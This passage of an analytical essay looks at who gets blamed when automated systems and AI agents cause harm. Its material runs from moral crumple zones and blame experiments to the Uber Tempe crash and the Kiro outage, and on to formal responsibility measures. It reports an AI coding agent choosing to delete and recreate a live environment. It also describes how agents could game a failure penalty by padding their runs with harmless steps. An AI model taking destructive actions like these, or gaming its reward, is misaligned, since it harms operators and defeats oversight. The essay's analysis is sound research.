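- On the loop, the nurse can intervene when necessary.
- Out of the loop, people have effectively given up control once the system is running.

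Participants held the AI about equally responsible whether the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. Their ratings of the nurse were similar in and on the loop, but differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, when the nurse was out of it. These participants made little distinction between approving each decision and being able to intervene, though lawyers and regulators put a lot of weight on that difference.

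The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the AI responded to the considerations its human overseers cared about and whether anyone properly understood it. When these safeguards were missing, participants shifted blame towards the hospital's IT staff, who had designed the system, and the board, which had commissioned it. But their ratings of the nurse didn't change significantly. If people judged the billing case in the same way, learning about the badly designed review queue would make them blame the company's managers without blaming the reviewer any less, which could help make the reviewer a moral crumple zone.

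### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what participants knew. Participants in the lending studies knew only that a team had failed, so they had to guess who had been free to prevent it, while those in the hacking studies knew who had chosen to break the law. Meier and colleagues also made it clear who had violated a norm, which left less room for assumptions about what people and machines are usually like.

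The studies also make different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues asked whether a person gets more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. Carro and Lagnado mainly compared the user with the AI in the same story. An AI system can get most of the responsibility but still less than a human colleague would have, as it did in the first lending study. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, likewise notes that whether people blame machines more or less than humans depends on the comparison.

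All of this means that an accurate report of the billing case could lead readers in quite different directions. Consider three ways of summarising it:

> The billing team deleted a customer's records. The engineer asked for a repair, and the agent chose to delete the records. The reviewer approved the deletion without checking it properly.

The lending experiments suggest that people who read the first version would look for a responsible human. In the second, the agent made the harmful choice, so people might blame it more than the engineer. The third identifies a human failing, so people would probably blame the reviewer. None of the summaries mentions the manager's standing permission or the 200 approvals.

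### Can we trust answers about imaginary cases?

These experiments are useful for finding which details affect people's judgments, because researchers can change one detail and keep the rest of the story the same. They are a much less reliable guide to how much blame a real person would get. Participants usually read a few paragraphs about strangers and recorded their judgments on sliders. No one lost a job because of their answers, and the people they judged couldn't reply.

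The samples are also limited. The lending and hacking studies recruited only native English speakers, which matters because Earp and colleagues found differences between countries. The survey by He and colleagues covered a single company, where nearly a third of the participants developed, designed or studied AI at work. Earp and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and described ChatGPT to participants as a new technology they might have heard of. People who now use such systems every day may judge Robin differently.

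Individual judgments also varied widely around the averages. In the first lending study, the standard deviation was 33 points when the teammate was an AI system and 24 when it was a person. An average increase of 7 points is small compared with that variation, so it is a poor guide to how any particular manager would judge an employee.

Even a perfect survey would measure only what people think, and they may be wrong. Participants in the lending studies took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI system, although nothing in the story suggested that they personally had done anything wrong. Someone investigating a real failure could guard against this kind of mistake by imagining that the agent had been a human colleague and asking whether they would still blame the same person. If not, they should be able to say which fact about the agent justifies the difference.

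## When do people take the blame for a system's failure?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator sometimes takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that buckles in a collision to protect the people inside. The system's design and the news coverage afterwards can be enough to shift the blame to the operator, even if nobody intends it.

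### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that helped carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup water couldn't get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

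The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

The operators did make the accident worse. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish points out that "human error" generally means the operator's error, although humans also design control rooms.

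Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer turned off the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling the plane. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The plane's angle to the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot began to lower the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the stall. The crew had four minutes and twenty seconds between the sensors freezing and the crash.

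French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the pilots' training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had mostly flown aircraft that pilots mainly monitor, so they had little practice at flying by hand, which they suddenly had to do.

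Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does that and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public learned of this, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones, where operators take the blame for a system's failure, are most likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. This seems plausible, but the Therac-25 also had an unusually clear defect,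 so the delay may not be why the technicians escaped blame.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's operator, was behind the wheel so that she could take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

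| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.2 | The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause, during which it held back from braking and gave no alert. |
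| About 1 | Vasquez looked up at the road. |
| 0.2 | The pause ended. The car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away. |

Uber had added the pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

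About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it test more cars. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, which was enough to prevent the crash. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their inattention as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

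The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked a neighbouring county to decide on charges. That county's attorney returned the case, finding "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but giving no reasons (Polk, 2019). Polk also thought the video of the collision was probably misleading, and recommended asking an expert what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

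Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said that she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her personal phone, which was on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee.

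Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, so there was good reason to blame her. But several people at Uber could also have prevented it, and they had months to think about their decisions. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and missed Herzberg. Even so, Vasquez was the only person to face a criminal charge.

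### From monitoring to blame

The pattern begins when automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch for failures. The NTSB reviewed research in settings from air traffic control to industrial plants and concluded that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. The more reliable the system is, the less likely its operator is to notice when it fails. People also lose skills they no longer need to practise.

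People may trust a system even when they have good reason not to. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, yet every participant followed it instead of taking a clearly marked safe route.

The system hands back control, or asks for approval, when it meets something it can't deal with. The person then has to work out what is happening before they can act. In Tempe, the alert sounded a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

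When investigators look for the cause of a failure, the person's act is easy to find. A flight recorder captures the moment a pilot pulls back on the stick, and a camera captures an operator looking at a phone. The decision to employ one operator instead of two may have been made in a meeting months earlier, and unless somebody asks about it, the operator's mistake looks like the whole explanation.

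Sometimes a person can't avoid blame whatever they do. Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare cases. If they overrule the algorithm and a child comes to harm, people will blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and it turns out to discriminate, people will blame them for that.

Htin says that regulators who require people to do a task nobody can reliably perform are in effect requiring them to fail. That is true of some jobs, but better design can make others manageable. For instance, a court could ask judges to write down their own reasoning before they see an algorithm's risk score, and a hospital could give staff practice at spotting its diagnostic system's mistakes.

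### Approving an agent's actions in bulk

People may approve an agent's requests without checking them carefully, even though an agent that needs permission to act seems safer than a car that drives itself. A reviewer who has approved 150 harmless commands will probably expect the next one to be harmless too. The agent also sends each request when it is ready, whether or not the reviewer has had time to understand the last one. Requiring more approvals can make the reviews less careful, because each one leaves less time for the others. Each approval still leaves a record with the reviewer's name on it.

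One remedy is to ask the reviewer to approve fewer actions. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team that runs Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Of the agent's actions, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. If the same share of the 200 commands in the billing case only read data, about six would need approval, and the reviewer could spend over an hour on each.

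This makes the reviewer's job more realistic but doesn't remove the problem. In Somarouthu's example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and within 14 minutes the agent had written a diagnosis that ruled out the competing explanations. The engineer on duty had to read it, decide what to do and type one sentence. That is a much better use of an engineer's time than approving commands all day. But the engineer relied on the agent's account of the evidence, and if that account had been wrong, the record would still have shown that a person made the decision.

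### Who caused the Kiro outage?

Kiro was also the subject of a public argument about blame. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour outage. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make some changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran.

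According to the newspaper's other findings, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS gave the agent the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer didn't need the second person's approval that was normally required. A senior employee said this outage and another involving AI were "small but entirely foreseeable".

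Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said that somebody had misconfigured a role, a set of permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the outage affected only a service for tracking customers' costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

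These accounts are compatible, because the Financial Times explained what led to the attempt to delete the environment, and Amazon explained why nothing stopped it.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but a person might not have. To check Amazon's claim that the involvement of AI was "a coincidence", we would need to know how often engineers with a similar problem choose to delete everything and start again. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is relevant, but even if AI tools make no more mistakes than people do, their mistakes could be more destructive.

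"User error" also leaves it unclear who made the error. The engineer who used Kiro may not have been the person who misconfigured the role, and someone else presumably decided to let an agent inherit all of an engineer's permissions. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking how many employees used it. This doesn't show that the engineer felt pressured to use Kiro that day, but it shows that using it was company policy and not just one engineer's preference.

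The claim that an AI tool decided to delete the environment is incomplete too. Readers who saw only the headlines would have missed the permissions and the lack of a second approval, which made the agent's choice so damaging. The newspaper may also have been wrong about the other outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

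After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to its live systems. According to The Decoder, these changes fit poorly with the claim that the problem was simply user error. The changes don't really contradict that claim, because peer review catches human mistakes as well as an agent's, and companies will be slower to fix problems if people treat every fix as an admission of fault. But the new rule implies that AWS could have prevented the outage by requiring peer review earlier, which makes it hard to put all of the blame on one user. The rule also puts another person between the agent and the live system, and if AWS gives that person too many requests to check, it will have created another moral crumple zone.

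A similar argument began in March, after problems with Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. Amazon said that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have.

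This is a better explanation than "user error" alone because it includes the engineer, the tool, the wiki and the missing safeguard. But Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is odd because the bad advice came from an AI tool.

Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, the reference was gone before staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon may have been correcting a mistake or protecting a product it sells, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

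### When "the AI did it" is the excuse

Amazon blamed a user and defended its AI, but organisations can also make the AI the scapegoat. Killoran and Park (2026) warn in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that an institution can say "the algorithm made the decision" and so draw attention away from the people who designed the system and chose to use it. The people with the power to fix the problem then have less reason to do so.

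In a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, families of patients who had died allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved. They say the company knew 90% of its denials were wrong but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

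UnitedHealth's defence relies on its reviewers, not on the algorithm. Even if that defence is accurate, it still matters how long the reviewers had for each case and what happened to those who disagreed with the algorithm.

Killoran and Park don't think we should dismiss people who blame AI as confused. An AI system can't be morally responsible, but a complaint about one can help to locate a real defect. They divide complaints into three kinds:

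- Ignorance, as in "I don't know how it works", suggests that the system needs to be easier to understand.
- Diminished control, as in "I couldn't change what it decided", suggests that people have lost authority they need.
- Condemnation, as in "it should never allow that to happen", suggests that the system has crossed an ethical or safety limit.

If the billing company's customer complained that the agent should never have been able to delete the records, the complaint would lead an investigator straight to the manager's standing permission. So complaints are a useful place to start. But Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often complaints identify the right defect. The experiments on blame also found that people's judgments depend heavily on how they hear a failure described, so people who complain may only be repeating a headline.

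### A test for fair blame

The Therac-25 technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong with the machine, except through patients who complained of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but had misleading information and, according to Elish, too little authority to correct it. The junior pilots of Flight 447 had the authority to fly the plane but only a few minutes to act and little relevant practice. These cases suggest four questions to ask before blaming someone for failing to prevent a harm:

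- Information: could they tell what was about to happen?
- Time: did they have long enough to understand it and act?
- Skill: did they have the training and practice to know what to do?
- Authority: were they able and allowed to stop it?

A person needs all four to prevent a harm, so lacking any one of them is normally an excuse, unless they lack it through their own fault. Vasquez didn't know Herzberg was in the road, but only because she wasn't looking. Someone who had all four is open to blame, though others may deserve blame too.

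The test applies both to the reviewer in the billing case and to whoever decided that one person should handle 200 approvals a day.

| | The reviewer | Whoever set the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Saw the command, but perhaps not which records it would delete | Knew the number of approvals, or could easily have found out |
| Time | Two minutes and twenty-four seconds on average | Probably days or weeks |
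| Skill | Depends on their training in reading such commands | Needed only to divide a working day by 200 |
| Authority | Could reject a command, but perhaps not slow the queue | Could add reviewers or reduce the number of requests |

The manager's standing permission would have let the command run even if the reviewer had rejected it, so it is unclear whether the reviewer had authority over it. We can set the permission aside, following Hart and Honoré's method of testing for causes. Without it, a rejection would have stopped the command, so the reviewer did have authority in the relevant sense. But the company should explain why it asked somebody to review commands that could run anyway.

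If discovering that the command was dangerous would have taken 20 minutes, the reviewer deserves little or no blame for missing it. If the command was plainly an instruction to delete all of a customer's records, the reviewer could have read it in ten seconds and should have stopped it. The reviewer would also deserve some blame if the company allowed reviewers to reject anything they couldn't check and this one approved the command anyway to finish early. An investigator would need to see the command as it appeared on the reviewer's screen and find out what happened to reviewers who fell behind.

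### Reviews that don't assign blame

People may not answer questions about a failure honestly if they could lose their job over the answers. A blameless review tries to avoid this by looking for causes and remedies without deciding who was at fault.

People in aviation have long argued for this approach. Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in accident investigation whom Elish cites, wrote in 1974 that calling something "pilot error" doesn't explain why it happened. He wanted investigators to use more specific categories, such as errors induced by the aircraft's design. If investigators report only that a pilot raised the nose during a stall, an airline can tell its pilots not to do that. The manufacturer can also change the stall warning if investigators report that it stopped when the stall was at its worst.

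The NTSB investigates aviation and other transport accidents on this principle. Its investigations have no opposing parties and don't determine anyone's liability, and the law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In the Tempe case, it made recommendations to Uber, federal regulators and the state of Arizona. By the time it published them, Uber had gone back to two operators, installed cameras that alert a supervisor when an operator looks away for several seconds, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

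But this did not protect Vasquez from blame. The NTSB listed her inattention first in its statement of probable cause, and NHPR repeated this finding when it reported her sentence. The legal bar applies to lawsuits for damages, so prosecutors could still charge her. A blameless review also doesn't compensate anyone, so Herzberg's family had to settle with Uber separately.

Amazon reviews its own incidents through a process called Correction of Error, which it says it uses to learn from them whether or not they affected customers. These reviews may well prevent outages, but Amazon is investigating its own products and can decide what to publish. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, is independent of the companies it investigates and publishes its findings.

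The billing company could use a blameless review to find out why the reviewer approved the deletion. The reviewer might admit that they stopped reading the commands properly after lunch, which would give the company a good reason to shorten the queue. But if the reviewer expects a manager to use that answer in a disciplinary hearing, they will probably say they read every command carefully.

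## Can a harm be divided into shares by calculation?

The billing company might learn from a blameless review why its reviewer approved the deletion, but not how much of the $100,000 loss to attribute to the reviewer, the manager or the agent. Computer scientists have devised formulas that could calculate these shares. The formulas start from counterfactual causation, the idea behind asking whether a harm would have happened without someone's act.

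The manager's permission passes that test only if we first set aside the reviewer's approval, and vice versa. Hart and Honoré's method does this. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turns this kind of adjustment into a measure by counting the changes it requires.

### How close an act came to being decisive

> Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this act. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Chockler and Halpern's example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

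In the billing case, the deletion would not have happened without the agent's command, so the agent's degree is 1. The approval becomes decisive only if we remove the permission, which is one change, so the reviewer's degree is 1/2. The manager's is also 1/2, for the same reason.

The measure seems to match ordinary judgments fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado that used a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than either the simple counterfactual test or a rule based on how far off each player's count was.

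However, the answer depends on how much detail the calculation includes. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. If the model includes only who threw, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy's degree falls to 0. Suzy's is then 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows for the possibility that Billy's perfectly aimed rock missed. The design of the billing software could affect the result in the same way. If the software checks for the permission first and then ignores the approval, the reviewer's degree falls from 1/2 to 0, a result similar to that of Kiener's account of who must answer.

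Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, to take account of what a person knew. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible beforehand, weighted by the probability of each situation. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner with a live bullet in only one rifle, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

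Suppose the billing reviewer didn't know about the standing permission and thought there was a 1% chance that the command would delete customer records. The reviewer's degree of blame is then 0.01. If the deletion was obvious from the screen, a lawyer could argue for using what the reviewer should have known, which would raise the degree of blame to 1. But for a reviewer who saw the danger and knew that the permission would let the command run anyway, it is only 1/2. Under this formula, the excuse that someone else would have done it therefore reduces blame.

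*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) accepts that blame in this sense is subjective. A marksman who is wrongly certain he has the live bullet has a degree of blame of 1 in his own eyes, although his degree of responsibility is 0.

### Shares that add up

The three degrees of responsibility in the billing case add up to 2, so they can't be used directly as shares of the $100,000. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains from cooperation, gives shares that always add up to the whole. Each party's share is the difference its arrival makes when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

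> Share of party i = the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of parties, |S| is the size of the group and v(S) is the harm the group produces without the others. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly that group has joined before party i. With three parties, listing the orders is easier.

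| Order of joining | Whose arrival completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Agent, permission, approval | Permission |
| Agent, approval, permission | Approval |
| Permission, agent, approval | Agent |
| Permission, approval, agent | Agent |
| Approval, agent, permission | Agent |
| Approval, permission, agent | Agent |

The agent completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, or about $66,667. The manager and the reviewer each get 1/6, or about $16,667.

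In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) explain that this way of dividing a harm appeals to people who want a fair formula because parties that contribute equally get equal shares and a party that makes no difference gets none. They also extend the method to cases that involve chance by comparing what each party did with the best it could have done.

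In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If it had braked, the first car would have had an 80% chance of stopping, and the second 40%. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. Nobody gets the remaining 0.12, which is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

This version could help protect an overworked reviewer, because someone who had little chance of preventing the harm gets a small share of it, which seems right. Suppose there were no standing permission, so the command needed only the reviewer's approval, and tests showed that a careful person given two minutes and twenty-four seconds catches 30% of dangerous commands. The reviewer's share would then be 15% and the agent's 85%. If the company had allowed enough time to catch 90% of them, the reviewer's share would be 45%.

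### What the shares leave out

The agent has the largest figure by either measure, but it is the only party that can't answer for the harm or pay for it. Someone has to decide who takes over its 2/3, a legal question that can't be settled by the formula. If we instead treat the agent as a tool, like the bullet in Nissenbaum's comparison, and leave it out of the calculation, the manager and the reviewer get 1/2 each, and the reviewer's part of the loss triples to $50,000.

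Neither measure accounts for who had a duty to prevent the harm. The manager and the reviewer get equal figures even if checking commands was the reviewer's whole job, and the figures would not change if a hacker had forged the approval. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, which matter for moral judgments. Mu and Najib likewise say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

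A company could also reduce each person's figures by adding more people who can approve a command on their own. Suppose a second reviewer had also had that power and had approved the command. Each of the three people would then have a degree of responsibility of 1/3 and a Shapley share of only 1/12, while the agent's share would rise to 3/4. Each person would look less responsible, although the system would be no safer. If the command had needed approval from all three people, each would have had a degree of responsibility of 1.

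### Finding the step that went wrong

Before anyone can calculate shares of a harm, someone has to work out which actions contributed to it. An agent's log can run to more than a hundred steps, so researchers have tried to automate finding those actions.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by teams of AI agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the decisive error in each failure, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best automated methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

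Newer methods are much more accurate. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the responsible agent 72.3% of the time and the faulty step 52.7% of the time by tracing how each step used the results of earlier ones. In one run, an agent correctly retrieved a table of popular films, but a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the table with another ranking, and the team answered five instead of six. The method correctly identified the comparison as the error, rather than the retrieval or the final answer. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy, with 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step.

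Long runs are still difficult. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reached 32.8% on the benchmark's longer, hand-crafted set and 50.0% on its shorter one.

Asking a strong model directly works about as well on the long set. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time and the right step 35.7%, while the older Opus 4.8 named the right step 39.3% of the time. These percentages seem to come from 28 runs, so one more correct answer would add nearly four percentage points.

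It may be possible to identify faulty steps more accurately. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a small open model, and these found the faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter runs. Directly prompting the same model to find it worked in 14.3% at best.

Scores are much higher on tests that use errors planted by researchers. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures from a benchmark called TraceElephant. *ReCast* (2026) scored 35.7% on one part of TraceElephant and 27.0% on the other.

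A planted error can leave clues that make it easier to find without understanding the failure. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) found that in 636 of 811 runs by one system, the planted step was the only one that didn't match the system's own record of its instructions, which was enough to identify it. They removed that record before testing their method.

For natural failures, the best methods find the exact step where the error occurred about a quarter to half of the time, depending on the benchmark. That is useful for debugging, especially since Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of runs, but it is far too unreliable for deciding who pays for a harm.

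Better accuracy wouldn't solve the problem in the billing case. By this definition, the agent's command is the only decisive error, so even a perfectly accurate method would identify the agent and leave out both people.

Even experts sometimes find it hard to name a single culprit, and those who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled items that allows for more than one reasonable view of a failure. That approach seems a better model for investigations of real harm.

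### The responsibility tensor

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace a faulty component to the people and organisations behind it. The method starts with a list of who developed, deployed or maintained each part of the system. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm minus what that probability would have been without the party's decisions. The party is assigned responsibility in proportion to this contribution, but only if a reasonably informed actor in its role could have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification or monitoring.

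The results go into a "responsibility tensor", a table with three dimensions. Each entry gives one party's responsibility for one harm under one heading, such as standards, regulation or professionalism. To get a single figure for a party, you multiply each of its entries by the weight of the heading and add the results. The weights sum to 1.

Hu and colleagues work through the example of an agent that navigates websites. A monitoring program flags two warning signs well before the task ends: a badly aimed search and a detour to an outside search engine. They trace the first to a skill developer who set no limits on what the agent could look up, and the second to a platform operator who didn't restrict where it could go. They assign some responsibility to the agent's developer for not testing how the parts worked together, and almost none to the user.

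The example has no final percentages because nobody has set the weights. The warning signs are also less clearly linked to the companies than they seem. The monitor gave the badly aimed search a risk score of 0.51, which means that runs containing such searches often fail. The score doesn't show that limits set by the skill developer would have prevented this failure.

The proposal has two advantages over a bare Shapley calculation. It assigns responsibility only to human parties, so the agent gets none, and it doesn't hold people responsible for harms they couldn't have foreseen. But it treats foreseeability as all or nothing, so a remote but foreseeable risk counts as much as an obvious one.

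The causal part also fails on the billing case. If we remove the manager's permission, the deletion is still certain, so the manager's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, and so is the reviewer's. Hart and Honoré's test was meant to avoid this mistake. If we treat the whole company as one party, removing its decisions removes both the permission and the approval, so its contribution is 1.

### Charging agents for their mistakes

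Some researchers want to use shares of responsibility before anything goes wrong, to influence how agents behave. Mu and Najib calculate what agents would do if each treated its share of responsibility as a penalty, by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. In the junction example, each car weighs a shorter journey against responsibility for a crash. If the designer penalizes responsibility too lightly compared with lost time, driving through without braking may still be the better strategy.

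*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty to train AI models. Its system, FlowRight, trains the agent that designs a workflow and the agents that carry it out. Normally they would all learn from one score for the whole task, which can't show which of them caused a failure. FlowRight also penalizes each role by the proportion of its own steps that caused the failure. An agent that designed ten steps, two of which caused the failure, loses 0.2 before weighting. The rest of its reward depends on factors such as whether the workflow finishes and whether the answer is correct.

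Training several roles together raised a small model's average accuracy from 32.1% to 37.1%, while training one role alone raised it to 34.9%. These gains reflect the whole training method, not just the penalty for failures.

If the penalty depends on the proportion of an agent's steps that are faulty, the agent could reduce it by adding harmless steps. An agent with two faulty steps out of 20 loses half as much as one with two out of ten. The penalty also counts every faulty step equally, whether it wasted a minute or deleted a customer's records. Designers could correct this by weighting steps by the harm they do, but they would have to choose those weights too.

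### The same facts, different shares

These calculations all assume that the log is complete and that somebody has drawn the right causal model from it. The table shows how the Shapley shares in the billing case change with what the calculation includes, even though the events stay the same.

| What the calculation includes | Agent | Manager | Reviewer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command, permission and approval | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | None |
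| Also the engineer's request, without which the agent would have done nothing | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | Engineer: 5/12 |
| Also the decision on workload (but not the request), assuming a reviewer with more time would have rejected the command | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | Whoever set the workload: 1/12 |
| Only the permission and approval, with the agent as a tool | None | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |
| The agent and the company, with its staff as one party | 1/2 | Part of the company's 1/2 | Part of the company's 1/2 | None |

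The reviewer's share ranges from 1/12 to 1/2, or from about $8,333 to $50,000. The third row matters most for avoiding a moral crumple zone, because including the workload halves the reviewer's share. But an investigator who has only the agent's log can't include the workload.

The second row has a different problem. The engineer, who made a reasonable request, gets the same share as the agent because the formula counts every necessary condition, whether or not there was anything wrong with it. Someone has to decide who acted wrongly and remove the innocent conditions before calculating, but that decision is most of what we wanted to get from the calculation.

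Calculation could still help check whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions. In every version that separates the two people, the reviewer's share is no larger than the manager's, so an investigator who wanted to put most of the blame on the reviewer would have to point to something other than causation, such as carelessness or a special duty to check.

### Who would set the weights?

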